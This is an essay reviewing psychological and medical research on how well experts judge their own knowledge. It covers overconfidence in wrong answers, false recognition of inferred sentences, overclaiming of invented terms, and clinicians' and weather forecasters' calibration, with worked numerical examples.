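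Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared experts with nonexperts in three studies, on climate science, psychological statistics and investment. "Metaknowledge" is their term for knowing how much one knows and where one's knowledge ends. The physician Dinerstein (2024) describes their method in *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’*. Han and Dunning identified experts by title or degree and recruited nonexperts through online services. Participants answered questions about the field and rated their confidence in each answer as a percentage.

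Dinerstein's sample questions require different kinds of knowledge. One is whether the air has warmed by about 3.1 °C on average over the past 100 years. (The real figure is much lower.) Answering it requires remembering the figure, or at least having a sense of which figures are plausible.

In the investment question, someone buys $1,000 worth of stock with $500 of their own money and $500 they borrowed. The stock loses half its value, and the investor sells it for $500. All of that goes to repay the loan, so the investor has nothing left. A person who overlooks the loan will probably answer $250 and may see no reason to doubt it.

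The statistics question asked whether *p* = 0.03 means that the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) has a 3% chance of being true, which is a common misunderstanding. The *p* value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed *if* the null hypothesis is true. Someone who has never heard of a *p* value has to guess, but a psychologist may have believed the wrong definition for twenty years.

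Han and Dunning found that experts were less overconfident overall than nonexperts and surer of their correct answers. But experts were also at least as sure of their wrong answers as nonexperts were of theirs. They did little better than nonexperts on Murphy's resolution, a measure of how well a person's confidence separates answers likely to be right from the rest. According to Dinerstein, the results were the same whether the researchers defined expertise by credentials or by years of experience.

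The groups probably differed in more than expertise. People who sign up for online studies and people with advanced degrees are likely to differ in education, age and reasons for taking part, and any of these could affect how they use a percentage scale. These differences matter more when comparing average confidence between the two groups than when comparing confidence in right and wrong answers within one group.

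### The experts' advantage after allowing for difficulty

The experts got more answers right, so the hard-easy effect alone would have made them less overconfident. The John Templeton Foundation, which supported the research, attributes their advantage to having more right answers and being rightly confident about them. That would make them similar to Expert A in the table.

Dinerstein reports a stronger result. He writes that once Han and Dunning accounted for the difficulty of the questions, the experts' better calibration disappeared and they showed "greater overconfidence than citizens". This would make them similar to Expert B. The paper's abstract doesn't mention a reversal. The reversal may have occurred only in the climate study, because "citizens" describes members of the public answering questions about the climate more naturally than it describes the comparison groups in statistics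 or investment.

Both accounts imply that the experts' lower average overconfidence is poor evidence of better self-knowledge. It is much less certain that experts are worse than other people when difficulty is equal, and repeating that as a general finding would be a mistake.

Equal difficulty is also hard to define for two groups like these. Suppose 40% of climate scientists miss one question and 40% of the public miss another. The questions are equally difficult by that measure, but probably for different reasons. Many members of the public will have known nothing about the subject and guessed. The scientists are more likely to have misremembered something or been misled by the wording, and people who make those mistakes don't feel that they are guessing. A comparison that equalises the scores may therefore give the experts more questions that produce confident errors.

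### Why experts may be surer of their errors

Han and Dunning's most quoted finding, about experts' wrong answers, has been retold in a stronger form. Their abstract describes experts' confidence in these answers as "equal to higher", but the CFA Institute's *What Do Experts Really Know?* (2024), a fund manager's post on a blog for investment professionals, says that experts were more likely to show *greater* confidence. This omits the "equal", which means that experts were not clearly more confident in their errors in every comparison.

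Glenberg and Epstein describe an earlier experiment with a similar result. In Bradley (1981), undergraduates ranked their knowledge of 12 subjects, took a short test on each and rated their confidence in every answer. Students did better in the subjects they ranked higher, but they were also more confident in their wrong answers in those subjects. Glenberg and Epstein took this to mean that the "experts" were less likely, or less willing, to admit ignorance. Bradley's students had no credentials, and their ranking, like the one in the Texas studies, reflects only how much they believed they knew. The experiment gives some support to Han and Dunning's finding because a similar pattern appeared with such a different measure of expertise.

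Han and Dunning conclude that expertise "conceals awareness of what one does not know". But experts could produce the same results even if they were no worse than novices at noticing their own ignorance. In an invented example, a novice and an expert each answer 100 true/false questions. Both are 90% sure whenever they have a definite belief about the answer. When they have none, they guess, say they are 50% sure, and get half of those questions right.

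| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Has a correct belief (90% sure) | 30 | 80 |
| Has a false belief (90% sure) | 10 | 8 |
| Has no belief and guesses (50% sure) | 60 | 12 |
| Right answers | 60 | 86 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 14 |
| Average confidence in right answers | 70% | 87% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 60% | 73% |
| Bias | +6 | −1 |

The expert is less overconfident than the novice but more confident in both her right and her wrong answers, as in Han and Dunning's results. Yet she always admits when she has no idea, as the novice does. She is more confident in her wrong answers only because learning the subject has removed most of her guesses. Three quarters of the novice's errors are guesses, which lower the novice's average confidence in wrong answers, while more than half of the expert's errors are false beliefs.

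The same thing may have happened in Bradley's experiment, since a student's wrong answers are more likely to be guesses in her worst subject than in her best.

Self-classification is another possible explanation. If an investor thinks "I do this for a living" and adds ten points to his confidence in every answer, he will be surer of both his right and wrong answers. This would be a real failure of self-knowledge, because his confidence would also rise on questions he knew nothing about. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask people to mark their guesses and compare how confident experts and novices are in them. They can also ask about things that don't exist, where nobody can have learned a false answer. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* that real experts were less likely to claim knowledge of such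 things, while people who merely considered themselves experts were more likely to.

The low Murphy's resolution of Han and Dunning's experts is also weaker evidence than it appears. To calculate it, a researcher groups a person's answers by how confident he or she was in them. If *fₖ* is the share of answers given at confidence level *k*, *aₖ* the proportion of those that are right, and *a* the proportion right overall, then:

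Murphy's resolution = Σ *fₖ* × (*aₖ* − *a*)²

The expert in the example gave 88 answers at 90%, of which 80 were right (.909), and 12 at 50%, of which half were right. The novice gave 40 answers at 90%, of which 30 were right, and 60 at 50%. This gives:

expert: .88 × (.909 − .86)² + .12 × (.50 − .86)² = .018

novice: .40 × (.75 − .60)² + .60 × (.50 − .60)² = .015

The expert and the novice have about the same Murphy's resolution, which measures how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. But the highest possible value is *a* × (1 − *a*), where *a* is the proportion of answers that are right. That is .24 for the novice, who gets 60% right, and only .12 for the expert, who gets 86% right. The expert achieves 15% of her maximum and the novice 6%. Gamma would be .82 for the expert and .50 for the novice. So when two groups have different scores, a similar Murphy's resolution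 doesn't show that they have similar insight into their answers.

None of this shows that Han and Dunning's experts were good at recognising their errors. Han and Dunning also used a simpler measure, Yates' separation, which is the difference between a person's average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. For the expert in the example, the difference is only about 14 points, so her confidence in an answer gives some indication of whether it is right but would often be misleading.

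### Errors that reach the person taking the advice

A person who asks for advice hears how sure the expert is before finding out whether the answer was right, so they need to know how often answers given with that much confidence are wrong. In the example, 8 of the expert's 88 confident answers are wrong (9%), compared with 10 of the novice's 40 (25%). The expert is clearly the better person to ask, even though she is, on average, more confident than the novice when she is wrong.

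The expert's advantage in accuracy can nearly disappear when someone checks the doubtful answers. Suppose an organisation gets a second opinion on every answer given at 50%, and the second opinion is always right. Before checking, the novice made 40 errors and the expert 14. Checking removes 30 of the novice's errors and 6 of the expert's, which leaves 10 and 8. The expert still saves a lot of work, because she needs 12 second opinions and the novice needs 60. But she now makes only 2 fewer errors than the novice, down from 26, because the errors her knowledge prevented were mostly ones the novice would have flagged anyway.

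Confidence in errors can matter more than average calibration. Experts who doubt a wrong answer tend to look it up or ask a colleague, but they have little reason to check one they feel sure of. The people they advise are usually less able to find the error unaided. Average calibration doesn't reveal such errors, because doubt about right answers can cancel out confidence in wrong ones.

In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, anaesthesiology residents answered 13 scored items on how to establish brain death. They got 80.9% right but called only 64.2% of their answers confident, so by the usual measure they were underconfident by 16.7 percentage points. This figure is only a rough guide, because calling an answer confident isn't the same as giving a probability. A resident who is 80% sure of every answer, but calls an answer confident only when she is 95%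 sure, would look extremely underconfident.

The residents were right in 90.8% of the answers they called confident and in 63.3% of the others. Even so, 50.5% of them gave at least one confident wrong answer, and 5.8% gave three or more. On the nine items that the researchers considered critical to safety, the average rate of confident wrong answers was 6.3%, about the same as on the whole test.

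By the published counts, about 158 of the 1,719 confident answers were wrong, as were about 352 of the 959 unconfident ones. Checking every unconfident answer would have meant reviewing 36% of all answers and would have caught 69% of the errors. If someone had looked only at the average and urged the residents to trust themselves more, some of the 352 unconfident errors might have become confident ones.

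The confident errors seem to have been spread widely among the residents rather than concentrated in a few especially overconfident people. Residents averaged about 0.77 such errors each. If the errors had been scattered at random, about 54% of residents would have made at least one, close to the 50.5% who did. Retraining the worst individuals would therefore have removed only a small part of the problem. The survey didn't include people without medical training, so it can't show whether training made such errors more or less common.

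### Stored knowledge and new texts

All of these studies used questions that people answered from what they already knew, so the studies didn't test whether a specialist can tell how well she has understood a document she has just read. Confidence in a quiz answer depends on how firmly a person holds a belief and how quickly it comes to mind. While reading, a specialist can also use signals that a quiz doesn't provide, such as noticing that two passages disagree or that she couldn't explain the last page.

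The mix of questions also affects how often experts make confident errors. If a researcher includes many questions based on common misconceptions, experts will make more of these errors than they would at work, where such questions may be rare. Dinerstein uses Han and Dunning's results to explain experts' mistakes during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the quiz questions had established answers that an expert could have learned, while much of what officials had to decide in 2020 did not. Unlike a wrong answer on the quiz, a mistake about the new virus didn't necessarily mean that the expert lacked knowledge available at the time.

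The false beliefs that quizzes uncover could still affect how specialists read. For example, a psychologist who thinks that *p* = 0.03 means a 3% chance that there is no effect will draw the wrong conclusion from a paper that reports this value, and he won't stop to check because every word in the sentence is familiar. A student who has never seen a *p* value will understand less of the paper, but she'll know which sentence to ask about. The psychologist might notice the conflict with his own belief if the paper explained the term, but papers written for specialists seldom do.

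## What experts wrongly think they have read, know or can explain

Specialists can misjudge a text even when everything they learned is correct, unlike the psychologist who misreads *p* = 0.03 because he learned something false. They may remember reading a statement that they only inferred, or feel that they know a term because they know the field it seems to belong to. They may also wrongly believe they can still explain something they mastered years ago. Psychologists have mostly studied these errors with short memory tests and rating scales, so the experiments show how an expert could miss a fault in a document, but not how often this happens.

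### Sentences that were not in the story

Arkes and Freedman (1984), in *A demonstration of the costs and benefits of expertise in recognition memory*, tried to explain why experts remember so much. Several theories of memory predicted the opposite, because related facts interfere with one another and experts know many of them. Arkes and Freedman proposed that experts infer what must have been there, which lets them recover items they would otherwise have forgotten. This should help them in most situations, but not when a test includes something they could infer but never saw.

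In Arkes and Freedman's first experiment, students had one minute to read each of four baseball stories of about 170 words. They then took a 45-question baseball quiz, did some arithmetic, and rated whether each of 16 sentences had appeared word for word in a story, from 1 (absolutely positive that it had) to 7 (absolutely positive that it had not). Arkes and Freedman compared 16 high scorers on the quiz, who averaged 37 correct answers, with 16 low scorers, who averaged 3. Half the sentences came from the stories, and each of the others was a counterpart to one of these, as in the examples below.

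| Relation between the sentences | In the story | Not in the story | Better at telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bench moved up to second base | Bench moved up to third base | Experts |
| Synonym | The basemen expected a "sacrifice" | The basemen expected a "bunt" | Novices |
| Inference | The runner from third scored | The batter was safe at first | Novices |

The last example takes some knowledge of the rules. With one out and runners on first and third, the batter hit a ground ball and the fielders tried to get two players out on the same play. If they had succeeded, the inning would have ended and the run wouldn't have counted. Since the runner scored, the batter must have been safe. Experts gave the unseen sentence saying so an average rating of 2.6, compared with 3.8 for novices. They were surer of having read it than the novices were of the sentence that was actually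 in the story.

The experts' conclusion was correct, though, and they were wrong only about whether the story had stated it. They would have done well on an ordinary comprehension question, such as whether the batter reached first base. They failed to monitor where a piece of information came from, which can happen even when a reader understands the text perfectly.

In another story, a manager brought in a new pitcher to face a left-handed hitter, and because of a mistake in the materials, the unseen sentence called the pitcher a right-hander. Managers usually choose a left-hander in that situation, so the experts could tell that the sentence was unlikely and rejected it more firmly than the novices did (4.7 against 3.4). Their knowledge led them to accept sentences that fitted the story and reject those that didn't, whether or not they remembered the wording.

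The second experiment used stories set around Ohio University, with 16 of its students as the experts and 16 University of Oregon students as the novices. One story mentioned steamboats on "the river" near a town that Ohio students knew to be on the Ohio River. The Ohio students again did better on unrelated sentences and worse when they could infer the unseen one. The synonyms gave no reliable difference this time. When a sentence naming the university's Grover Center came up before its counterpart about "the gym", the Ohio students recognised the name and all rejected the counterpart.

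Each experiment used only two synonym pairs and two inference pairs, and every student saw the same sentences in the same roles, so the size of the effect could depend on the particular wording. However, the experts' advantage on the unrelated sentences makes it unlikely that they simply read less carefully.

These results suggest that experts are most at risk of error when a text omits something they expect. Suppose a contract lacks a notice period, which such contracts almost always contain. A lawyer may mentally fill it in while reading and later remember having seen it. A layperson who doesn't expect a notice period won't notice the omission either, but he has nothing to fill in, so he may be less likely to say, if asked, that the contract gives one.

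Arkes and Freedman think the same process could make experts overconfident in their conclusions. They cite an earlier experiment by Arkes and Harkness in which trainee speech and hearing therapists read a list of symptoms of Down's syndrome. Trainees who recognised the condition later remembered reading symptoms that weren't on the list. If experts count inferred evidence as observed evidence, a diagnosis will seem better supported than it is. This explanation is plausible, but neither of the 1984 experiments tested it, because the students made no diagnosis or similar judgement.

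### A weaker memory or a lower threshold

In *The Dark Side of Expertise*, Castel, McCabe and colleagues (2007) found a similar drawback of expertise with single words. Forty students studied 11 animal names that are also the names of American football teams, such as dolphins and broncos, and 11 body parts. Ten minutes later they recalled as many as they could. The half who knew more about football recalled more of the animals, but they also more often "recalled" team names that had not been on the list (eagles, panthers and cardinals). The two halves recalled body parts equally well.

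Castel and colleagues attribute the extra errors partly to inefficient monitoring. But the 11 studied names and the 3 unstudied ones together make up all the animal names in the league. A fan who realised this and listed every such team would get 11 right and 3 wrong without remembering any of the words. The scoring also favoured novices, because only those three names counted as errors, and a novice might wrongly recall "tigers" instead. And students made slightly more errors of this kind with parts of the body, a category everyone knows well. The football fans' errors may therefore be ones that everyone makes in a familiar category.

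False memories of this kind can have two causes. People may be unable to tell studied items from unstudied ones, or they may need less of a feeling of familiarity before they say "I saw that". Signal detection theory separates the two using the hit rate *H* (the share of studied items that a person says they saw) and the false alarm rate *F* (the share of unstudied items that they say they saw):

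*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means the person is better at telling the two kinds of item apart. A lower *c* means they say yes more readily. In the invented example below, a football fan studies logos from football and from hockey, which they don't follow. The last two rows give two possible results for football.

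| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey logos | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Football logos, with a lower threshold | 84% | 35% | 1.38 | −0.30 |
| Football logos, with a weaker memory | 70% | 35% | 0.91 | −0.07 |

False alarms rise from 20% to 35% in both cases. But with a lower threshold, hits rise too, and the fan is as good as before at telling studied logos from unstudied ones.

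Johnson, Simpson and Brady (2025), in *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, a poster for a vision science conference, found the lower-threshold pattern in fans of professional football and ice hockey. Fans called logos from their own sport "old" more often, whether or not they had studied them, but remembered logos from both sports equally well. In a second experiment, fans remembered unfamiliar photographs of games better when the photographs came from their own sport. Johnson and colleagues conclude that expertise doesn't really impair memory. Herzmann and Curran (2010), in *Experts’ memory*, likewise found that car experts recognised cars more accurately than novices, who made more false alarms.

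The change in *c* doesn't show that fans became less cautious, because the same figures would result if their threshold stayed the same and every logo from their own sport felt more familiar. Johnson and colleagues' explanation is similar. They think the fans couldn't tell whether a logo felt familiar from the experiment or from earlier exposure. In that case the fans' memory is sound, but they don't allow for having seen the logos many times before. This is still a monitoring problem, though a smaller one than being unable to tell what they studied.

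The logo experiment doesn't explain away the baseball result. A lower threshold should have made experts readier to accept both the sentences they had read and those they hadn't. But for the synonyms, Arkes and Freedman found that experts were *less* inclined than novices to accept the sentences they had read. The experts had forgotten some of the exact wording, presumably because "sacrifice" and "bunt" meant the same thing to them, so they, unlike novices, didn't need to remember which word they had read.

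Specialist documents contain both kinds of material. A standard clause that a lawyer has read hundreds of times resembles a logo, and she could easily believe she saw it in today's contract when she saw it in last week's. The facts of the case are more like the photographs, and her knowledge should help her remember them. She is therefore more likely to overlook a missing or altered standard clause than an unusual fact. Still, experts can miss even a direct conflict with what they know. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) studied people who miss contradictions with their own knowledge, such as those who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They concluded that even experts sometimes rely on shortcuts instead of retrieving what they know.

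### Terms that do not exist

An expert may recognise terms in a document that someone made up. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, studied overclaiming, which is claiming to know made-up things. In one study, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which were invented: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

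The link was also specific to the subject, in that people who thought highly of their knowledge of biology overclaimed particularly in biology, which a general habit of boasting wouldn't explain. The researchers tested for boasting more directly by warning some participants that some terms were fictitious. *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) reports that those warned said "never heard of it" more often. Self-perceived experts still overclaimed more than others, so they apparently believed what they said.

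The researchers tested whether feeling like an expert causes overclaiming by randomly assigning people to an easy quiz about famous American cities, a quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz came away thinking they knew more about geography, and then claimed more familiarity with non-existent places such as Cashmere, Oregon. There is a real Cashmere in neighbouring Washington, which some people may have half remembered, but random assignment should have spread them evenly across the groups. The easy quiz can't have taught anyone about Cashmere, so it must have changed how people interpreted a faint sense of familiarity.

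Fradera's title presents this as a claim about experts, but people's opinion of their own knowledge predicted overclaiming in the 2015 research, and many people with a high opinion of their knowledge are not experts. In their 2024 paper, Atir and colleagues separated actual knowledge from people's opinion of it. Combining 17 of their own studies, they found that people who knew more about a topic overclaimed less. Comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology supported this, as did an experiment that manipulated expertise. They call the protective effect of knowledge "modest", and it was greater among people who saw themselves as experts.

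The 2015 and 2024 results are compatible if knowledge improves people's ability to tell real terms from invented ones (*d′*), while thinking of themselves as experts lowers their threshold for saying yes (*c*). The hypothetical example below sets *d′* at 1 for people who know little and 2 for people who know a lot. It sets *c* at 0.5 for people with a low opinion of their knowledge and 0 for people with a high one.

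| Actual knowledge | Opinion of own knowledge | Claims to know a real term | Claims to know an invented term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 50% | 16% |
| Low | High | 69% | 31% |
| High | Low | 69% | 7% |
| High | High | 84% | 16% |

These two assumptions reproduce the published pattern. Knowledge reduces overclaiming, self-belief increases it, and knowledge makes more difference among people with high self-belief (a drop of 15 points rather than 9). But most experts and many novices judge their own level correctly, so the typical expert has more self-belief than the typical novice. In this example, that difference cancels the benefit of knowledge, and the two are equally likely to claim to know an invented term. With slightly different numbers, either group could overclaim more.

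Experts' overclaiming, then, is better described as a lower threshold for claiming to know a term than as an inability to tell real terms from invented ones. Atir and colleagues also found that knowledgeable people judged terms more automatically, while those who knew less deliberated more, which may have given them a false sense of familiarity. If so, telling people to think harder about whether they know a term could make some of them overclaim more.

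A little formal teaching may increase confidence faster than knowledge. In *Learning more than you can know*, Atir and Dunning report that students who took an introductory finance class claimed more familiarity with bogus financial terms than students in a comparison class. A class in psychology and law had a similar effect, which was still present two years later. When the researchers randomly assigned people to basic training on GPS or on another topic, those trained on GPS overclaimed more about it and were more confident about real material the training hadn't covered. The training had this effect partly by giving people a rough framework into which they could fit a plausible but wrong meaning. A student who knows what "deduction" and "fixed rate" mean can work out a meaning for "fixed-rate deduction" and mistake it for something she already knew. The baseball experts made a similar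 inference about the batter at first base, but the student's inference is false.

The physics students in the 1987 study were closer in training to these students than to physicists. If a few courses make people feel like experts without doing much to keep them from misjudging what they understand, the decline in the physics students' relative accuracy might not continue among people with far more training.

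The surrounding text also affects what people think they know. In a 2025 paper summarised by OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of the journal that published it, people were more likely to claim knowledge of invented terms such as "reversed index" when these appeared among well-known terms like "bond" and "debt" than among obscure ones like "hurdle rate". Recognising the real terms led people to infer that they knew the topic, and therefore the invented terms too. A specialist reading in her own field nearly always sees familiar terms, so she may pass over a meaningless or misused one because it sounds like something she must have come across.

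### Explanations that experts can no longer give

Recognising a term is less demanding than explaining how something works, and people can be wrong about that ability too. Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked people to rate how well they could explain various topics, write full explanations, and then rate their understanding again. Their measure was the change in a person's own rating:

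illusion of understanding = rating before explaining − rating after explaining

If a graduate rates her understanding at 6, struggles to write an explanation and then lowers her rating to 4, her score is 2. Someone who starts at 3 and stays there scores 0, even if his explanation is much worse than hers.

Fisher and Keil compared more and less educated people on two kinds of expertise. People with more education judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar, which Fisher and Keil call passive expertise. But even they lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain topics from their college major. A third experiment suggested that this happened because people didn't realise how much detail they had forgotten since studying the subject.

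On this account, the error begins when a person forgets something they knew, and poor monitoring keeps them from noticing. An economics graduate may once have been able to explain step by step how a central bank's interest rate affects prices, so her confidence was justified at the time. Years later she remembers the conclusion and that she understood it, but not the steps.

Self-classification could produce a similar result, since having a degree in a subject is also a reason to give a high rating. If forgetting is responsible, ratings should fall more among people who graduated long ago than among recent graduates, and hardly at all among specialists who use the details every day. The year of graduation should matter much less if people rely only on the label. A college major is also a loose definition of expertise, because many graduates never work in the field they studied.

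The measure has weaknesses. Both ratings are opinions, so a fall doesn't show that the second rating was right. Expertise also raised the first rating, which left more room for a fall. The fall may not be specific to the topic, either. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that people who tried to explain how a zipper works then said they knew less about how snow forms. Part of what Fisher and Keil measured could therefore be a general loss of confidence after a difficult writing task. But that doesn't readily explain why educated people's ratings held up on familiar topics, unless those explanations were easier to write.

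Forgotten detail matters when a reader has to check an argument. Suppose a report on interest rates leaves out a step or gets one wrong. A reader who could still produce the steps herself could compare them with the report. The graduate who remembers only the conclusion will see that the report reaches the right one, and may take her agreement with it as a sign that she has followed the reasoning. She may also not notice that she had forgotten a step, since it can look familiar as soon as she reads it.

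Writing an explanation without looking at the text would reveal gaps in experts' understanding, and they may be more willing than beginners to try it. In *The paradox of explaining*, Atir and Risen found that explaining new material was one of the most effective ways to understand it, but the learners who felt least knowledgeable were the most reluctant to do it. Answering a few easy questions made learners feel more knowledgeable and more willing to explain. An easy quiz had also made people claim to know towns that don't exist, so the same boost to confidence can lead people to overlook gaps in their knowledge or encourage them to try explaining, which would reveal those gaps.

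## Clinicians reading case files and the role of feedback

Most of the experiments so far used material that nobody reads for a living, such as lists of team names or short texts about baseball. Studies of clinicians reading case files are closer to a specialist's ordinary work. Researchers have given clinicians written cases and asked them to judge the patient and say how sure they were. These studies also help to show whether years of practice teach people how far to trust their own reading.

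### One patient's file in four parts

The best-known study of this kind was published by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp in 1965. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook by Scott Plous, describes how eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates read the case of "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old man with a history of "adolescent maladjustment". The first part of the file introduced Kidd as a war veteran who worked as a business assistant. The later parts covered his childhood, school and college years, and time in the army and afterwards.

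After each part, all 32 readers answered the same 25 questions, which required them to form an impression of Kidd's personality. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right. The readers also estimated the probability that each answer was correct, from 20% to 100%.

| Read so far | Correct answers | Average confidence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 26.0% | 33.2% | +7 |
| Parts 1 and 2 | 23.0% | 39.2% | +16 |
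| Parts 1 to 3 | 28.4% | 46.0% | +18 |
| Whole file | 27.8% | 52.8% | +25 |

Confidence rose by about 20 percentage points between the first part of the case file and the last, while accuracy hardly changed. By the end, all but two of the readers were overconfident. They revised many of their answers as they read, changing on average 13 of the 25 after the second part and 8 after the fourth.

Oskamp found no reliable differences between the three groups and combined them, so the table applies to psychologists and students together. The lack of a reliable difference is weak evidence that the psychologists were no better than the students. With eight psychologists and 24 students taking a 25-question test, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about ±7 points due to luck. The whole sample was only 8 points above chance, so the psychologists could have been twice as far above chance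 as the students without the study detecting it.

The use of a single case is a bigger limitation. Kidd may have been an unusually misleading patient, or the file may not have contained what readers needed to answer the questions. If so, no reader's accuracy could have risen. The increase in confidence would still have been a mistake, since readers should not become surer of their answers when the file doesn't help them answer. Answering the same questions four times may also have made readers more confident. The study shows that reading more of a file can raise confidence without raising accuracy, but not how often this happens or whether it happens more to experts.

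Later research suggests that Oskamp's result wasn't limited to the Kidd case. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies of medical diagnosis in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (2025). In one study, extra information about a patient made clinicians more confident even though it had no diagnostic value. In another, clinicians who received all the information at once were more confident than those who had to gather it themselves. A specialist given a thick, complete file receives extra information, like the clinicians in the first study, and often receives it all at once, like those in the second.

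### Easier and harder diagnoses

Oskamp's questions were about personality, where the right answer is often debatable. Ashley Meyer and colleagues (2013) used medical cases with an established diagnosis. They gave 118 general internists in the United States four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians received each case in four stages: the history, the physical examination, general test results and the definitive test. After each stage they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

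The physicians correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. This is an extreme form of the hard-easy effect.

These ratings aren't probabilities, and a case that 94% of physicians get wrong is close to a trick question, so the figures can't show exactly how overconfident the physicians were. The small difference between the two ratings is more informative because it doesn't depend on how physicians translate their confidence into a number. They rated their confidence at 7.2 on the easier cases and nearly as high on cases they almost never solved.

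Before seeing the definitive result, the physicians could ask for more tests, second opinions, referrals or reference materials. The more confident physicians asked for fewer tests. As a group, they asked for more reference materials on the harder cases, where a colleague's opinion would have been most useful. But according to *Bold and Wrong*, an article from the medical malpractice insurer CRICO, they mostly didn't seek more tests or consultations for those cases.

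Even people who often seek help may not target it at the cases they get wrong. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, internal medicine residents wanted to consult further resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, but the difference was not statistically significant. They would have left about a third of their wrong diagnoses unchecked.

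### A newer study with sixty cases

Four cases are too few to tell whether an individual physician is surer of right answers than of wrong ones. Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making*, gave 52 French neurologists, emergency physicians and general practitioners 60 short descriptions of patients with acute headaches. For each patient, the physicians decided whether the headache needed investigation within 24 hours, then marked their confidence on a line from "I make my decision randomly" (scored as 50%) to complete certainty (100%). Half the cases were urgent under official guidelines because they contained at least one "red flag", such as a sudden onset or a stiff neck.

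The physicians were right 78.6% of the time and their average confidence was 87.5%, a bias of about 9 points. Forty-six of the 52 were overconfident. The bias was much smaller than the harder cases in Meyer's study would suggest, probably because most of the headache cases were not very hard.

The physicians were also slightly less confident when they were wrong. Lakhlifi and colleagues estimated average confidence at 89% when physicians correctly recognised an urgent case and 84% when they missed one. On average the physicians missed 8.4 of the 30 urgent cases, and someone told only that a physician was "about 84% sure" would have had little reason to suspect a miss.

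Physicians' confidence also did not reflect how difficult the cases were. Cases with a single red flag were the hardest, with a typical accuracy of 58%, compared with 87% for cases with none and 88% for cases with two or more, but average confidence did not differ reliably between the three groups. Meyer's study also found that physicians were about as confident on hard cases as on easier ones, although the hard cases here were far from impossible.

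At the end, the physicians estimated how many cases they had got right. Lakhlifi and colleagues report that these estimates were about 10 points too low on average. But they also report a median estimate of 83%, above the median accuracy of 78%, and at least three quarters of the physicians apparently gave estimates that high. These results can't both be correct, so we shouldn't conclude from this preprint that physicians are underconfident about their overall performance.

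### What experience adds

Lakhlifi and colleagues found no effect of seniority on either overconfidence or the ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones. They had 52 participants, most of whom had practised for ten years or less, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

According to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct*, Charles Friedman and colleagues (2005) gave long summaries of difficult cases to senior medical students, third-year residents and faculty internists. The summaries often left out results, such as biopsies, that would have led straight to the diagnosis. When confidence and correctness didn't match, students were overconfident in 25% of cases, residents in 41% and faculty in 36%. In the rest, they doubted a correct diagnosis.

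Students look least prone to overconfidence on this measure, but those who are rarely confident have few chances to be overconfident. The percentages also exclude cases in which confidence matched correctness, so a faculty member who seldom doubted a correct diagnosis could have a higher percentage than a student despite making fewer confident errors. The study therefore suggests that the kind of error changes with training, but doesn't establish that training makes self-assessment worse.

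The wider evidence is mixed. Of the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, 33 analysed how well confidence matched accuracy, and experience did not consistently improve the match. In some studies, experienced clinicians were better at recognising a complex case and lowering their confidence. In a study of medical students, calibration improved with years of education but not with scores on a test of medical knowledge. Time in training gives people more chances to find out when they were wrong, while a knowledge test measures only what they have learned.

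Written cases may also understate the skill of experienced clinicians. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes a study in which physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, from lists of the visible features, or from both. Residents were more accurate when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family practitioners and dermatologists were less accurate with the list, presumably because it interfered with their usual way of looking. A dermatologist who does poorly on a written case may therefore do better with a patient. This objection is weaker for specialists whose work consists of reading documents.

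### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the usual example of professionals whose confidence matches how often they are right. American forecasters have given probabilities in their rain forecasts since 1965. In 1977 the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler published an analysis of almost 25,000 forecasts made in Chicago over four years. When forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time, and the match was similarly close for most other probabilities.

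The forecasters achieved this with probabilities that ranged from near zero to near certainty, not by giving the city's average chance of rain every day, so they could also tell wet days from dry ones.

Researchers usually explain the forecasters' success by the conditions they work in. A forecaster makes the same kind of judgement many times a year and finds out within a day whether it rained, which is rarely disputed. Because she gave a number, she can also check how often it rained when she said 70%. A physician who wrote "probably viral" can't do this, because "probably" could have meant 60% or 95% and she may not remember how sure she was.

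Weather forecasters also get clearer feedback than physicians because a forecast doesn't change the weather. If a patient recovers after a physician diagnoses an infection and prescribes an antibiotic, the physician can't easily tell whether the diagnosis was right, the drug worked for some other reason, or the patient would have recovered anyway.

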